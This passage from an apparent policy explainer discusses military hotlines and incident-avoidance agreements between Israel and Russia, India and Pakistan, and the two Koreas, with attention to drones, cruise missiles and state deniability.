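A communication line can also fail because one side uses it too late. Israel and Russia set up a line in 2015 to avoid clashes over Syria. In September 2018, Syrian air defences firing at Israeli jets shot down a Russian plane instead, killing 15 people. Russia complained that Israel had given it less than a minute's warning of the raid, which Israel disputed. Russia responded by sending Syria better air defences and did not attack Israel.

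### Would regional rivals accept one?

India and Pakistan already have a military hotline, a 1991 agreement that bars each country's combat aircraft from flying within 10 kilometres of the other's airspace, and a 2005 agreement to give notice of ballistic missile tests. The 2005 agreement doesn't cover cruise missiles, and the 1991 agreement predates the drones that both countries now fly. Extending these agreements to cruise missiles and drones would be easier than negotiating new ones.

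India and Pakistan have not always used the channels they already have for warning each other. The BrahMos missile that India launched by accident in 2022 was over Pakistan for less than four minutes, so a call might not have arrived before it crashed, but India then said nothing for two days. Deniability is a deeper problem. Pakistan denied having launched any drones on the first night of drone attacks in May 2025. Part of the appeal of drones is that a state can deny they are its own, which it can't do with a warship. A state that wants to disown some of its drones will not agree to report every one that crosses a border.

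An agreement limited to accidents with openly acknowledged systems would require less of both sides. Both would benefit, since either could be the next to lose control of a weapon. Israel and Iran would need a third country to relay their messages, which would delay each one.

In 2018, during a thaw in relations, the two Koreas agreed to keep drones at least 10 kilometres from the western part of their land border and 15 kilometres from the eastern part. In December 2022 North Korea sent five drones into the South, and the South responded by sending its own into the North. South Korea suspended part of the agreement in November 2023, after the North launched a spy satellite, and the North then abandoned it altogether. The South suspended the rest in June 2024, and four months later North Korea reported drones over Pyongyang.
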